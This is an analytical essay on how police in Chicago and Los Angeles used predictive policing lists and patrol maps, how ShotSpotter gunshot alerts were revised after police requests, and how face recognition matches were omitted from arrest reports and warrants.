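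One of the five individual outcomes did differ. After adjustment, police were 2.88 times as likely to arrest a listed person for a shooting. The estimate is based on nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group, so two or three more or fewer arrests would change it considerably.

### Why police arrested more listed people for shootings

Saunders and colleagues doubt that the list provoked more shootings, since nobody they interviewed mentioned such a surge. They tried to check this using the dates of the shootings, because the list can't have provoked a shooting that came before it. But four of the nine arrests of people on the list had no shooting date on file. Of the other five, four were for shootings after the list came out, about the same proportion as among unlisted people.

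More frequent contact with police also accounted, statistically, for almost none of the difference in shooting arrests. Listed people were about 50% more likely to have at least one contact card, the form an officer fills in after talking to someone. Some of that gap may reflect only a difference in paperwork, because commanders had asked for contact with listed people and officers may have filled in cards for them that they wouldn't have filled in for others.

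The police's explanation was that, after a shooting, they looked at the people on the list as possible suspects. If so, detectives were using a list built to identify likely victims as a source of suspects. Saunders and colleagues allow that this "may have improved justice by identifying more perpetrators". Whether it did depends on how many of the nine cases held up in court, which the study did not track.

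The weighting can't rule out another explanation for the higher arrest rate. The unit that edited the list used its own intelligence, much of which was presumably not in the researchers' data. If staff added people they already suspected of violence, detectives might have arrested those people just as often without a list. The higher arrest rate would then reflect what police already believed, which the list would have passed on as a risk score.

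### The department's reply

A month before the evaluation came out, Superintendent Eddie Johnson said police were not using the list to target people for arrest, according to Chicago magazine's *Study Casts Doubt on Chicago Police's Secretive "Heat List"* (2016). This is hard to reconcile with what police told the researchers, unless he meant that being on the list was not in itself a reason for arrest.

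The department's main reply was that the model had changed. In a statement quoted by Fox News, it said that RAND had looked only at the first few months, that the findings were "no longer relevant", and that version 5 was more than three times as accurate. Saunders answered that better predictions would probably not alter her findings, because officers didn't know what to do with the list. The department also said that every district now used the list to plan interventions and that commanders reported on them each week. If this was true in practice, it would have answered her objection.

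Police had also cited the list's successes, reporting in May 2016 that three-quarters of that year's shooting victims, and 80% of the people arrested for shootings, were on it. The arrest figure is circular if detectives were using the list to find suspects. Both figures also depend on what "on the list" means. Version 5 scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, nearly 400,000 people. In the RAND data, 79% of homicide victims already had a criminal history, so a list of everyone with a recent arrest would contain most victims even if the scores predicted nothing. The same figures would be remarkable if police meant only a short list of top scorers.

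The developers later reported that 29% of their 400 highest-ranked people became involved in gun violence within 18 months. This version was far more accurate than the first, but if "involved" includes being a suspect, some of the accuracy could again come from how police used the ranking.

### What Chicago's Inspector General found

The department shut the programme down in November 2019. Two months later, the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General published its *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), which covered the last two versions. Neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5, so the claim of improved accuracy had no outside support.

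The only training material for commanders described version 3, and two commanders knew of no formal training. One commander guessed that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were. An officer who believed this would have read even a low score as a sign of gang membership. The department's own data identified 16.3% of people with a score as confirmed gang members.

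All sworn officers could look up scores, whatever their duties, and nobody monitored who did so or why. The county sheriff's office also had access under a signed agreement, although senior staff told the inspectors that no outside agency did. Prosecutors sometimes received scores with case records, and the mayor's office got emails that sometimes mentioned whether a victim or offender had a score.

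The scores also treated an arrest as proof of a crime. People kept the points from an arrest even if a court acquitted them, and a gunshot victim with no arrests had no score. A high score could help put a person into a programme of warnings and offers of social services. People who had been warned could face harsher charges if police arrested them again, even if their earlier arrests had never led to a conviction.

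From March 2015, officers wrote the scores into the narrative part of arrest reports. They also noted when the person had no score, which counts in their favour because officers who only wanted support for an arrest would have left that out. But a score in an arrest report doesn't show when the officer looked it up. The officer may have become interested in the person because of the score, or may have added it at the station after the arrest.

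The public could check very little of this at the time. The department released a version of the list in 2017, after a newspaper sued for it, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *CPD decommissions 'Strategic Subject List'* (2020).

### Points added after the choice in Los Angeles

Los Angeles began using a person-based programme called Operation LASER in 2011. Analysts were supposed to read crime reports every day, pick out people linked to violence or guns, and score them. A person got five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, having a handgun arrest, and having a violent crime on their record, plus one point for every "quality police contact" in the past two years. The 12 highest scorers in each police area became its "Chronic Offenders", and officers were to keep track of them.

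Inspectors visited eight areas for the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). In five areas, staff chose people based on verbal or other informal referrals from officers. Three of these areas then calculated points for the people they had chosen, to enter them in the programme's database. Two areas didn't use points at all. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had zero points, apparently because nobody had calculated their score.

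This is the clearest example in either city of a decision that came before the output meant to guide it. Anyone who opened the database would have seen a person with a score and naturally assumed that the score was why the person was there. The staff may not have meant to mislead anyone. The database had a field for points, and they told the inspectors openly how they had filled it in. The inspectors thought that many areas had compelling reasons for departing from the rules. An experienced officer may well know who is dangerous before the records show it. *Algorithmic crime prevention. From abstract police to precision policing* (Egbert and Esposito, 2024), a study of a German police analysis unit, likewise argues that combining local knowledge with algorithmic procedures can be useful.

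The points were supposed to test such hunches, but they can't do that if staff calculate them after choosing someone and keep that person whatever the total. The detailed scores that exist suggest that a check was needed. LASER was for violent and gun crime, yet 44% of the people with a detailed score had at most one arrest for violence, and about half had no gun arrests.

Officers could also raise a person's score by stopping them. A sergeant told Brayne that a man might get stopped one day for jaywalking and the next for not using his turn signal, "so that's two points". If each stop added a point, five trivial stops counted as much as a violent crime. Department staff later told the inspectors that a "quality" contact was one that involved a gun, but none of the documents they supplied defined the term. Some people in the database had between 20 and 45 contacts.

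The effects of being listed are harder to establish. About a third of the updates in the database recorded arrests, and in most cases the inspectors couldn't tell whether the arrests were connected to LASER. Another fifth described attempts to find people or check on them, which officers usually reported as unsuccessful. Seventy-nine entries used stock wording to report a failed search. Officers may have used it only to save typing, but it makes those entries poor evidence that anyone searched.

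The department's lawyers had approved a warning for the bulletins about listed people that being on the list was not grounds for a stop. One area's bulletins still told officers to stop the person or, in later versions, to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so". An officer who followed that instruction would have decided on the stop because of the list, then looked for a traffic violation to justify it and recorded the violation as the reason. The warning was meant to protect people from unjustified stops, but it also gave officers a reason not to mention the list when it had influenced them.

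### Parked cars and thirty-second visits

The department tracked how long patrol cars spent in LASER's high-crime zones and logged 138,498 hours for 2018. Just over half of those hours came from empty parked cars. The department defended counting them by saying that even an empty police car may deter crime. That is less plausible for cars parked at a police building than for cars on a shopping street. Three areas had drawn a zone around a police building, and cars parked there may have accounted for up to a third of the city's total hours.

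Excluding the parked cars, police spent about 4.6 hours a day in each zone, much of it answering calls. Officers spent about half an hour per zone per day on activity they started themselves, such as stops and extra patrols.

PredPol's logs for January 2019 recorded 24,247 visits by police cars to 1,359 boxes where the program predicted crime. About 74% of the visits lasted less than a minute, and more than half lasted 30 seconds or less. The most visited box, with 458 visits, contained a police building. Five visits were recorded as lasting over ten hours, but the officers' own logs showed them on calls elsewhere. A 30-second visit could be an officer deliberately making the police visible, as the program intended, or one driving through on the way somewhere else.

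The department had two systems for measuring the time officers spent in PredPol boxes, and their results differed widely. For 2018, one recorded 3,877 hours in the Devonshire area and the other recorded 901. For the Harbor area, the figures were 9 and 373. One system relied on officers to enter codes when they arrived and left, while the other used the car's location device. The inspectors gave up on comparing patrol time with crime in any detail.

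Seven months after the review, the department announced changes to PredPol. The police chief, Michel Moore, still said the city needed location-based strategies and denied that the program unfairly targeted Latino and Black neighbourhoods, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. LASER ended in 2019 and PredPol in April 2020. The department said it dropped PredPol because of the financial strain of the pandemic, but a year earlier the inspectors had written that the software cost the department nothing.

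### Officers who worked around the software

Some of these gaps may be deliberate. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2021) draws on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a criminal court. Staff at both worried that algorithms would devalue their skills and let managers watch them more closely. They resisted by complying slowly or half-heartedly and by obscuring the data about their own work. Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive tools move discretion to places where fewer people can see it. In the informal referrals in Los Angeles, for example, the important choice had already been made by the time anyone opened the database.

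On one ride-along in Los Angeles, Brayne saw an officer type in his location by hand so that the car's tracker would not register it. The officer explained that the police union opposed tracking. His motive had nothing to do with predictions, but the log looks the same as it would if he had wanted to hide his location. He carried PredPol's map as a printout because the laptop in the car could barely load a web page.

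Others thought the technology was useless. One group of officers gave their captain a Ouija board to mock his faith in algorithms. Another captain called person-based prediction "a civil liberties nightmare" and said he would never adopt it, but his division adopted it after he left. *The uberization of policing* (2020), a study of UK police organisations trying out predictive software, found that many officers were sceptical of it and a few were reluctant to use it.

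### Directed, justified or ignored

The evidence that police often ignored the predictions is fairly good. In Chicago it comes from direct observation of management meetings, and in Los Angeles two of the eight areas did not follow up the people on their lists. Brayne's fieldwork also supports this, though the officers she spent time with may have been unusually willing to complain. The short visits to PredPol boxes are weaker evidence, since managers may have wanted officers only to drive past.

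There is strong evidence that police used scores to justify choices they had already made, but only in how some Los Angeles areas picked people for LASER. That evidence comes from the staff who picked them. The evidence for stops and arrests is weak. Neither inspector general described an officer who decided to stop someone and then cited a score as the reason, and Los Angeles had told officers they couldn't use the list that way. Chicago's arrest reports are the most likely place to find such cases.

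Predictions can direct police when somebody insists on it. In a field trial by PredPol's developers, Mohler et al. (2015) found that patrols using the forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols based on analysts' predictions had no significant effect. The forecasts could hardly have made that difference unless officers went to the predicted areas. The best evidence that predictions direct police in ordinary use is Chicago's account of checking the list after shootings, together with nine arrests that have at least one other explanation.

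All three could be true of the same department. A detective might search the list for suspects while patrol officers threw away their maps. Most of the records that would show how common each was are missing or unreliable.

| Record | What it would help to settle | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Date each person joined the list | Whether police attention began before the listing | Los Angeles used a checkbox with no dates |
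| Date of each score calculation | Whether the score came before the choice | Three Los Angeles areas admitted calculating points afterwards |
| Log of who looked up a score, and when | Whether a score suggested a suspect or supported an existing suspicion | Chicago did not monitor access |
| Reasons for stops and arrests | Whether a prediction played any part | Los Angeles entries rarely mention LASER's role; Chicago reports give scores without showing their influence |
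| Patrol locations | Whether officers went where the map sent them | Two Los Angeles systems with conflicting totals |

The Markup could not establish whether officers in other cities spent their free time in PredPol's boxes, or whether the predictions led to any particular stop, arrest or use of force. Researchers have often studied the models instead. *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing*, a recent study, uses Chicago data to measure how gaps in crime records could expose some ethnic groups to too much or too little policing. In the study, these terms describe the model's predictions, not observed police behavior.

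Patrol data could help show whether officers followed PredPol's map, without anyone asking them about their motives. The program's boxes moved from day to day, so the same street was inside a box on some days and outside on others. If patrol cars spent no more time on a street on the days it was marked, officers were probably not following the map. The comparison would need location data for both marked and unmarked days, from trackers that officers had not switched to manual.

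## Gunshot detection alerts changed after the event

Gunshot detection is better documented than the use of patrol maps, because hardly anyone wrote down whether officers followed the maps. ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that alerts police to gunfire in more than 150 US cities. Its records can show when an employee changed an alert, and lawyers have obtained some of these records in criminal cases.

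VICE's *Police Are Telling ShotSpotter to Alter Evidence From Gunshot-Detecting AI* (2021) used court documents to argue that ShotSpotter often changes its alerts when police ask. The company, now called SoundThinking, sued for defamation. VICE got an important fact wrong, but the documents do describe employees reclassifying sounds and finding extra shots after police contacted them.

### From a noise to a forensic report

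Max (2023), in *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*, explains how the system works. Microphones on light poles, usually 15 to 20 per square mile, record noises that start loudly and fade quickly. Software estimates where a noise came from by comparing when it reached different microphones. This is called multilateration, or more loosely triangulation:

$$\lVert x - s_i \rVert - \lVert x - s_j \rVert = c\,(t_i - t_j)$$

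Here *x* is the source of the noise, *s<sub>i</sub>* and *s<sub>j</sub>* are two microphones, *t<sub>i</sub>* and *t<sub>j</sub>* are the arrival times, and *c* is the speed of sound, about 340 metres per second. If a noise reaches one microphone a second before another, it started about 340 metres closer to the first. The source could be anywhere on a curve of points that fit this difference. A third microphone gives a second curve, and the source should lie where the two cross. In a city, sound often bounces off buildings. A 34-metre detour delays it by a tenth of a second, which makes the estimate less accurate.

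The software also classifies the noise. It screens out probable fireworks and helicopters and sends the rest to human reviewers, according to the company's description quoted in *ShotSpotter Inc. v. VICE Media, LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2022). Police typically receive an alert within 45 to 60 seconds.

According to a confidential manual obtained by the Associated Press, these reviewers consider whether the noise has the rhythm of gunfire and whether its pattern on the screen looks like "a sideways Christmas tree", but a convincing recording can outweigh everything else. The company said in 2021 that reviewers disagreed with the software about 10% of the time. That figure combines cases where reviewers reclassified fireworks as gunshots with cases where they dismissed false alarms, so it doesn't show which kind of change is more common.

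The company says human review makes alerts more accurate, and that an analytics firm it hired has verified a 97% accuracy rate. Max, a Chicago-area public defender whose office has fought ShotSpotter evidence in court, objects that nobody outside the company knows how it trained the software. Max also cites findings that officers find no evidence of gunfire in 89% of the investigations that alerts prompt. A company executive told VICE that someone may have fired a gun even if police never documented evidence of it, which is true but also makes the 97% figure hard to check.

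Police can later ask ShotSpotter to review an incident again or to prepare a forensic report for court. In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *Investigation Of ShotSpotter's Practices Is Raising Questions*, the company said that analysts spend an average of eight hours on each report and use different tools from those that produce the alerts. It called the reports "100% exact" on the number, timing, order and location of shots.

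| Stage | What an employee can change | What the employee may know |
|---|---|---|
| Review within about a minute | Class, including single or multiple shots | The recording and the software's answer |
| Later request from police | Class, number of shots, location | That police want another look, and perhaps why |
| Forensic report | Number, timing, order and location of shots | The request and any earlier changes |

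The first review happens before police receive the alert, so the police account can influence only what the company does after police get in touch.

### Michael Williams and the firecracker

On 31 May 2020, someone in Chicago shot 25-year-old Safarain Herring in the head. Michael Williams, 64, drove Herring to hospital, and Herring died two days later. Williams said it was a drive-by shooting. Prosecutors charged him with murder, alleging that he fired the shot inside his own car. Video showed the car on South Stony Island Avenue at 11:46 p.m., when 19 ShotSpotter sensors picked up a loud noise.

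The software classified the noise as a firecracker with 98% confidence. According to a news report quoted in ShotSpotter's *Motion for Leave to File Surreply* (2022), a reviewer changed the classification to a gunshot within a minute of the noise's detection. The alert gave an address on South Lake Shore Drive, about a mile from where the video showed the car. A later forensic report gave an address close to the car.

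Williams's public defenders argued that employees had turned harmless data into the central evidence in a murder case. They said an analyst had moved the location by a mile, and VICE repeated this. But the original alert also included a map and coordinates that already pointed to the intersection named in the forensic report. IPVM's *Shotspotter vs Vice On Altering Evidence Allegations* reports the company's statement that the coordinates lay in a large park with a single address, and that the two sets of coordinates differed by only about 23 metres. Max cites a review that puts the usual accuracy of such systems at 10 to 25 metres, so a second calculation could easily differ by that much.

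The reviewer did change the classification from firecracker to gunshot, but the company is right that police could not have asked for the change. The reviewer was also probably right to correct the machine's high-confidence classification, since Williams himself said that someone had shot Herring in the street. Protesters were lighting fireworks in Chicago that weekend, which may have made the sound harder to classify.

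More importantly, the alert was weak evidence of who fired. Williams and the prosecutors agreed that there had been a gunshot, so an alert was likely on either account and its likelihood ratio was close to one. It may even have slightly favoured Williams, because the system, according to SoundThinking, is not designed to detect gunfire inside an enclosed vehicle, where prosecutors thought he had fired.

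Williams's lawyers asked for a Frye hearing, in which a judge decides whether a scientific method is accepted widely enough for a jury to hear evidence based on it. Three community groups supported the request in the MacArthur Justice Center's *Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2021). Prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence instead. A judge later dismissed the case for insufficient evidence, after Williams had spent nearly a year in jail.

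A lawyer at the Center told VICE that prosecutors "just ran away from it". The company says prosecutors withdrew the evidence because it had warned them that the evidence did not fit their theory about the car, and it credits this warning with Williams's release. Both accounts could be true, but according to an Associated Press investigation quoted by Techdirt, the company declined to say when it had contacted prosecutors or why it had prepared a forensic report on a shot supposedly fired inside a car. The company also told the Associated Press that the system can detect such shots under "certain conditions".

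### Silvon Simmons and the fifth shot

In the Simmons case, police contacted the company before anyone changed the classification. *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York, 2023) describes how, on the night of 1 April 2016, Joseph Ferrigno, a police officer in Rochester, New York, followed a car that resembled one linked to a suspect. Silvon Simmons, a passenger, got out and ran. Ferrigno fired four times and hit him three times.

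Ferrigno said Simmons had fired first. Simmons said he had no gun and had run because a stranger was pointing one at him. Police found a handgun a few feet from where Simmons fell, but the DNA on it was not his. Two civilian witnesses heard only four shots. A fifth gunshot would therefore strongly support Ferrigno's account.

| When | What happened at ShotSpotter | Sounds or shots |
|---|---|---|
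| 9:09 p.m., 1 April | Software classed the incident as "Helicopter" and sent no alert | 3 |
| Shortly before 1 a.m., 2 April | Employee Robert Bresler changed it to "Multiple Gunshots", "per customer" | 4 |
| The same night | Bresler found an earlier sound in a longer recording | 5 |
| 8 April | Another employee, Paul Greene, issued a forensic report | 5 |

The change from helicopter to gunshots was clearly right, because nobody disputes that Ferrigno fired four times. The software had missed a police shooting.

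The fifth sound is harder to judge. Mark Wiater of the Rochester police had asked Bresler to check a longer stretch of audio "for additional shots". A search like that can raise the count but is unlikely to lower it. Simmons's lawyers said Wiater had also mentioned that the shooting involved a police officer.

Wiater did not say how many shots he expected. Bresler asked, "How many shots at this location?", and got no answer. The two men were discussing several incidents, so Bresler may have been asking about a different one. Even so, an answer would have made his count of little use as a check on the police account.

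Bresler also said that he did not know who had fired or in what order. He found one sound followed about two seconds later by four in quick succession, which is the order Ferrigno described. If Bresler didn't know the order, the match is some evidence for his finding, because he could not have expected it from the request alone. Greene's report a week later is weaker evidence, because Greene knew that police had asked for more shots and Bresler had already recorded the extra sound in the incident notes.

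The sound could still have been something else. A longer recording is more likely to contain an unrelated bang. If bangs occurred at random, averaging one every five minutes, ten extra seconds of audio would have about a 3% chance of containing one, and an extra minute about an 18% chance. A gap of only two seconds makes coincidence less likely, but the chase itself could have produced a noise, such as a slamming car door.

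The surrounding audio might have shown how common similar noises were that evening, but the company had deleted it under its normal procedures. The judge in Simmons's criminal trial called this "troubling".

### What the courts decided about the recording

In October 2017, a jury acquitted Simmons of attempted aggravated murder and two other charges but convicted him of possessing a loaded gun. The trial judge threw out the conviction four months later, ruling that the jury should not have heard the recording or Greene's testimony that the sounds were gunshots. Prosecutors said that without the ShotSpotter evidence they could not prove Simmons had a loaded gun, and the judge dismissed the case.

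Simmons sued the police, the city and the company, alleging that they had conspired to fabricate the fifth shot. In 2023 the federal district court ruled for the company without a trial. It found no evidence that anyone had altered the audio or deliberately misclassified the sound, and concluded that Simmons had shown at most that the company was mistaken. His remaining claims against the police and the city went to trial in April 2024, and he lost.

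Simmons appealed, arguing partly that the jury should not have heard the recordings. Three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the verdict in *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (2025). They held that the recordings were relevant because a reasonable juror could hear five gunshots, and that Greene had adequately shown where the recordings came from. The system's initial classification of the sounds as three helicopter noises affected how much weight the evidence deserved but did not make it inadmissible. Simmons's lawyer had been free to question Greene about that classification.

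The appeals court considered only whether the trial judge had acted within his discretion. It did not decide whether the system was accurate or whether the first sound was a gunshot, and its order sets no precedent. *Court to ShotSpotter Critics*, by Clark, the company's chief executive, and Dooher, who manages its forensic experts, therefore overstates the ruling in calling it "fresh judicial affirmation" that the technology meets the highest standards of accuracy. Although Greene sometimes called the sounds "shots", the trial judge had barred ShotSpotter employees from giving an expert opinion that they were gunshots, so the jurors had to listen and decide for themselves.

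This arrangement deals with part of the problem, because jurors who hear the recording don't have to trust Greene's classification. But they already know what each side says happened when they listen, and they have far less practice than a reviewer at telling a gunshot from other loud noises.

### The company's denial and its suit against VICE

The company told VICE that human review is a standard part of its service and that a forensic analysis naturally finds more than a quick alert. It told IPVM that it had never altered a court-admissible forensic report to fit a police narrative, and called the accusation that it fabricated evidence "an outrageous lie".

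Neither case contradicts that denial, but the denial is narrower than VICE's accusation. Police contacted the company about Simmons before Greene wrote his report, so their request could have influenced the report without anyone altering it afterwards. At Simmons's criminal trial, Greene testified that employees change classifications on a customer's instruction "all the time". He added that the company had refused some requests but typically trusts police to be honest.

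In October 2021 the company sued VICE in Delaware for about $300 million over 15 statements in the article, a podcast and an editor's tweets. Judge Sheldon Rennie dismissed the case in June 2022. He found that Greene's testimony showed a "pattern of alterations", some of them at the request of police, although he used "alter" only to mean making something different. One tweet accused police of asking the company to "fabricate gunshots from thin air", but Rennie treated the tweets as protected opinion because they linked to their evidence. He also found too little evidence that VICE had knowingly or recklessly published anything false. His ruling doesn't mean that the company fabricated anything.

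VICE then added a note correcting its claim about the location in the Williams case and clarifying that the Simmons jury had heard a copy of the recording. In a press release, ShotSpotter (2022) said VICE had "vindicated the truth at the heart of our complaint". The correction does clear the company of moving the gunshot's location by a mile, and the ABA Journal updated *Public defenders say modified ShotSpotter coordinates were used to implicate client* to say so. But VICE kept its headline and its account of changes made after police requests.

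One of those changes came in the case of Ernesto Godinez, whom prosecutors charged with shooting a federal agent in Chicago in 2018. The original alert reported two shots, both fired by an officer in response. About an hour later, Chicago police asked the company to search for more. Greene found five, which the company placed near a doorway where video showed Godinez standing. The shell casings police found near the doorway are physical evidence of shots from there, but nobody could match them to the bullets that hit the agent.

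In both the Simmons and Godinez cases, police asked the company to look for more shots, and it found shots that fitted their account. Greene testified that such requests come in "on a semi-regular basis". Even careful analysts might often find extra shots, because police are most likely to ask when they have good reason to think the system missed something. Analysts may also hear what they have been asked to find. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how many of the requested searches found nothing, and whether analysts find as many extra shots when they don't know that police have asked.

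## Face recognition matches left out of police reports

People whom police identify through face recognition often don't know that software was involved, because the arrest report attributes the identification to a witness, an officer or "investigative means". Silvon Simmons's lawyers, by contrast, could question the fifth gunshot because they knew that police had used ShotSpotter. Police who leave out the software present its suggestion as ordinary police work, which is the reverse of agency laundering, where an official attributes a human decision to a machine.

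### How a search produces a suspect

Police start a face recognition search with a photograph of the person they want to identify, called the probe image, which is often a still from a security camera. The software compares it with images in a database, such as mugshots or driving licence photographs, scores each one for similarity and returns a ranked list of candidates. An analyst or detective then compares the candidates with the probe image and may choose one as a lead.

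A face recognition score measures how similar two photographs are, not the probability that they show the same person. In *State v. Tybear Miles*, a case before the New Jersey Supreme Court, the biometrics expert Michael King explained that each system calculates similarity in its own way and that police may set a low threshold to make sure the list of candidates is full (Fasciale, 2026). A search can therefore return a full list even if the culprit is not in the database.

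Large databases also contain many lookalikes. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that British police can search more than 19 million custody images. Even if only one in a million photographs of other people scored above the match threshold, a search would return about 19 of them.

Operators have a lot of discretion when they choose one candidate from the list. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) quotes Jennifer Coulson, a trained image examiner for the state of Michigan, who picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of candidates in a watch theft. She said she "loved" the thickness of his lips and cheeks. Williams was innocent, and Detroit police arrested him partly because of her choice. In November 2025, South Wales Police paid damages to a man they had wrongly arrested after a face recognition search. The software had ranked 31 other candidates above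 him, so blind faith in it can't fully explain the arrest.

### Photographs that detectives edited or replaced

In April 2017, a camera in a New York pharmacy recorded a man apparently stealing beer. The picture was too blurred for a face recognition search to return useful matches. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so detectives searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead. They picked someone from the results who they thought resembled the man in the pharmacy, and police eventually made an arrest.

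Clare Garvie, a researcher who has trained defence lawyers on police use of the technology, lists less drastic edits in an affidavit. Officers have mirrored half a face to make a whole one, blended the suspect's photograph with someone else's, and used software to turn a face towards the camera by filling in the hidden part from an average face. New York detectives also pasted a model's closed lips over a suspect's open mouth. These edits add information that was not in the original, but the face recognition software scores the whole face as if it belonged to one person.

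Garvie described the New York practices in a 2019 study for Georgetown University. The police department did not dispute the facts and said it was reviewing its protocols, according to Security Sales & Integration's *NYPD Used Celebrity Lookalikes to Alter Facial Recognition Results, Researchers Say*.

The detectives wanted the search to return somebody, but nothing suggests that they wanted a particular person, so their case differs from that of a dog handler who already suspects a driver. A detective who knows that the search used a photo of a film star can treat the result as a rough hint, but an investigator who is told only of a "possible match" can't know that the score measured how much the candidate looked like Woody Harrelson.

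Some forces also search with images that are not photographs of a real person. Staffordshire Police told Wilding that it had used composite images, a modern version of the police sketch. One of the academics who developed the system said the recognition rates were "very poor". In a 2013 test of sketches and composites, a commercial program searched 10,000 photographs and included the right person in its top 200 at most 6.7% of the time. Picking 200 photographs at random would have included the right person 2% of the time.

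### What arrest reports say instead

The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) is based on records requests to more than 100 US police departments. Thirty supplied arrest reports or warrants, covering more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states over four years. Officers routinely failed to tell defendants about the software and often attributed the identification to something else.

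Police in Evansville, Indiana, said they had identified a man from his tattooed arms, long hair and old booking photographs. Police in Pflugerville, Texas, credited "investigative databases". Internal records showed that both departments had used face recognition. Both descriptions could still be true, because an officer could have compared the tattoos after the software supplied the booking photograph.

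A Louisiana detective wrote in a sworn statement that a "credible source" had advised him to look at Quran Reid, but the source was face recognition software. The wording is hard to defend because, even if somebody passed the result to the detective, a judge would take "credible source" to mean a person with some knowledge of the crime. Reid, who lived in Atlanta and said he had never been to Louisiana, spent six days in jail in 2022 before his lawyer pointed out that he had a mole on his face and the thief did not.

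The reporters used the Miami police's detailed logs to count 2,500 searches over four years, in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests. Only about one in 16 of the people arrested learned that police had used face recognition. The local state attorney said that police had not told her office either in the vast majority of cases, so prosecutors could not have decided whether to disclose it.

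The figures are incomplete because most of the departments the Post approached did not supply reports, and the reporters could not reach every defendant. Miami's police said they had sometimes used the software only to find the social media accounts of people they already suspected. Officers also left out matches so often that this looks more like routine than a decision about each case. It would be more suspicious if they disclosed strong matches and hid weak ones, but the figures don't show whether they did.

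In Coral Springs, Florida, each face recognition search result came with an official instruction to police: "Please do not document this investigative lead". A deputy chief said the department would disclose the source of a lead if someone asked during a criminal case. But a defendant with no reason to suspect a search is unlikely to ask, and asking may not help. *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026) cites a 2025 Michigan decision as an example of courts rejecting as "too speculative" requests to find out whether police had used the technology.

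Police say that a match is only a lead and that they don't list every tool they use. This is a reasonable answer when the later evidence doesn't depend on the match. If detectives follow a lead and find the stolen goods in the suspect's kitchen, how they got the name matters less to the question of guilt. It matters a great deal if they then find only that the suspect looks like the person in the footage, because the software suggested the name based on that same resemblance.

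### An Ohio affidavit

Software companies can also encourage omission. Clearview AI's contracts with several departments say that police may not use its results in any court filing.

That restriction mattered in a Cleveland murder case. In February 2024, detectives used street cameras to trace a gunman to the area around an apartment building. Days later, they saw a man there with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk. They sent pictures of him to a regional intelligence centre that used Clearview. A detective then stated in a sworn search warrant application that police had "received an identification" through the centre. The ACLU of Ohio reports that, according to police testimony, the search had returned "multiple photos of multiple people".

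In its report, the centre told investigators to treat the results as leads, verify them independently and keep them out of court filings. A detective who followed the last instruction had an innocent reason not to mention the software, but that instruction did not justify calling a lead an identification.

The suspect, Qeyeon Tolbert, lived in the building, and officers who searched his apartment found a pistol and a dark Adidas tracksuit. The gunman had worn dark Adidas clothes. The trial judge suppressed the evidence, but Judge Calabrese (2025), in *State v. Tolbert*, sent the case back because the trial judge had never decided whether the affidavit was misleading. That question is hard to decide because the detectives had other reasons to suspect the man in the pictures. In a later appeal, defence lawyers and civil liberties groups argued that the detective had "scrubbed" face recognition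 from his affidavit (NACDL, *Ohio v. Tolbert*, 2026).

### Kimberlee Williams and the bank's memo

In December 2019, someone impersonated a customer at a bank in Montgomery County, Maryland, and withdrew cash. Yu and Wessler, lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), write that a bank investigator sent the thief's picture to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face recognition search and sent back the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland.

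According to a letter from the ACLU (2026) to the county's police chief, the bank's March 2020 memo to Detective Brandon Mengedoht mentioned "facial recognition software" but did not say who had run the search, which picture they had used or how many other candidates had come up. In an April email, Mengedoht wrote that he was unsure how the bank had identified Williams and would need "a separate verification". The ACLU found no sign that anyone carried one out.

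Another detective, Michael Adami, applied for the charges. He wrote that "the bank investigator developed Williams as the suspect" and that he had confirmed this by comparing photographs. He also mentioned that police in Oklahoma had arrested her in 2017 over bad cheques, but he did not mention face recognition. Williams spent six months in jail in 2021 before prosecutors in three Maryland counties dropped their cases.

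The ACLU accuses Adami of misleading the court, since he had read the bank's memo and knew about the software. The documents are good evidence that the court did not get information the police had, but weaker evidence that Adami intended to mislead it. Mengedoht had sent his email to two other people, so it does not show that Adami knew of the doubt. The county had no face recognition policy at the time, and Adami may have thought of the bank as his source and his own comparison as the check. The Banner reported that the Montgomery County police declined to comment, citing an active investigation.

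Whatever he intended, the word "developed" suggests that the bank had built a case. A magistrate who knew that software had searched for someone who looked like the thief would have given less weight to a detective's opinion that Williams did.

Police in the other two counties received even less information. The bank investigator told them that the thief had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the Montgomery County case. They may never have known about the face recognition search. A single match from an unknown program would have looked to them like agreement between a bank and another police force.

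### Evidence that repeats the match

Police often confirm a match by showing a witness the candidate's photograph among photographs of other people. The witness is supposed to provide independent evidence, but the software chose the candidate for looking like the culprit, and police may have chosen the others less carefully. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told the Post that a witness may be unable to tell the lookalike from the culprit: "Of course they're going to pick him."

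Suppose a witness would pick the culprit's photograph 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect's 10% of the time. A pick then has a likelihood ratio of 6. If police started with a 50% chance of having the right person, a pick would raise it to 86%. If the innocent suspect is instead a lookalike whom the witness would pick 50% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the probability after a pick to 55%, though the witness may sound just as certain.

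A line-up and a detective's own comparison are both weak checks on a match, because the software has already picked someone who looks like the person in the image. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests in which a match had tainted a line-up. In other wrongful arrests, including Kimberlee Williams's, an officer's comparison was the only confirmation of the match.

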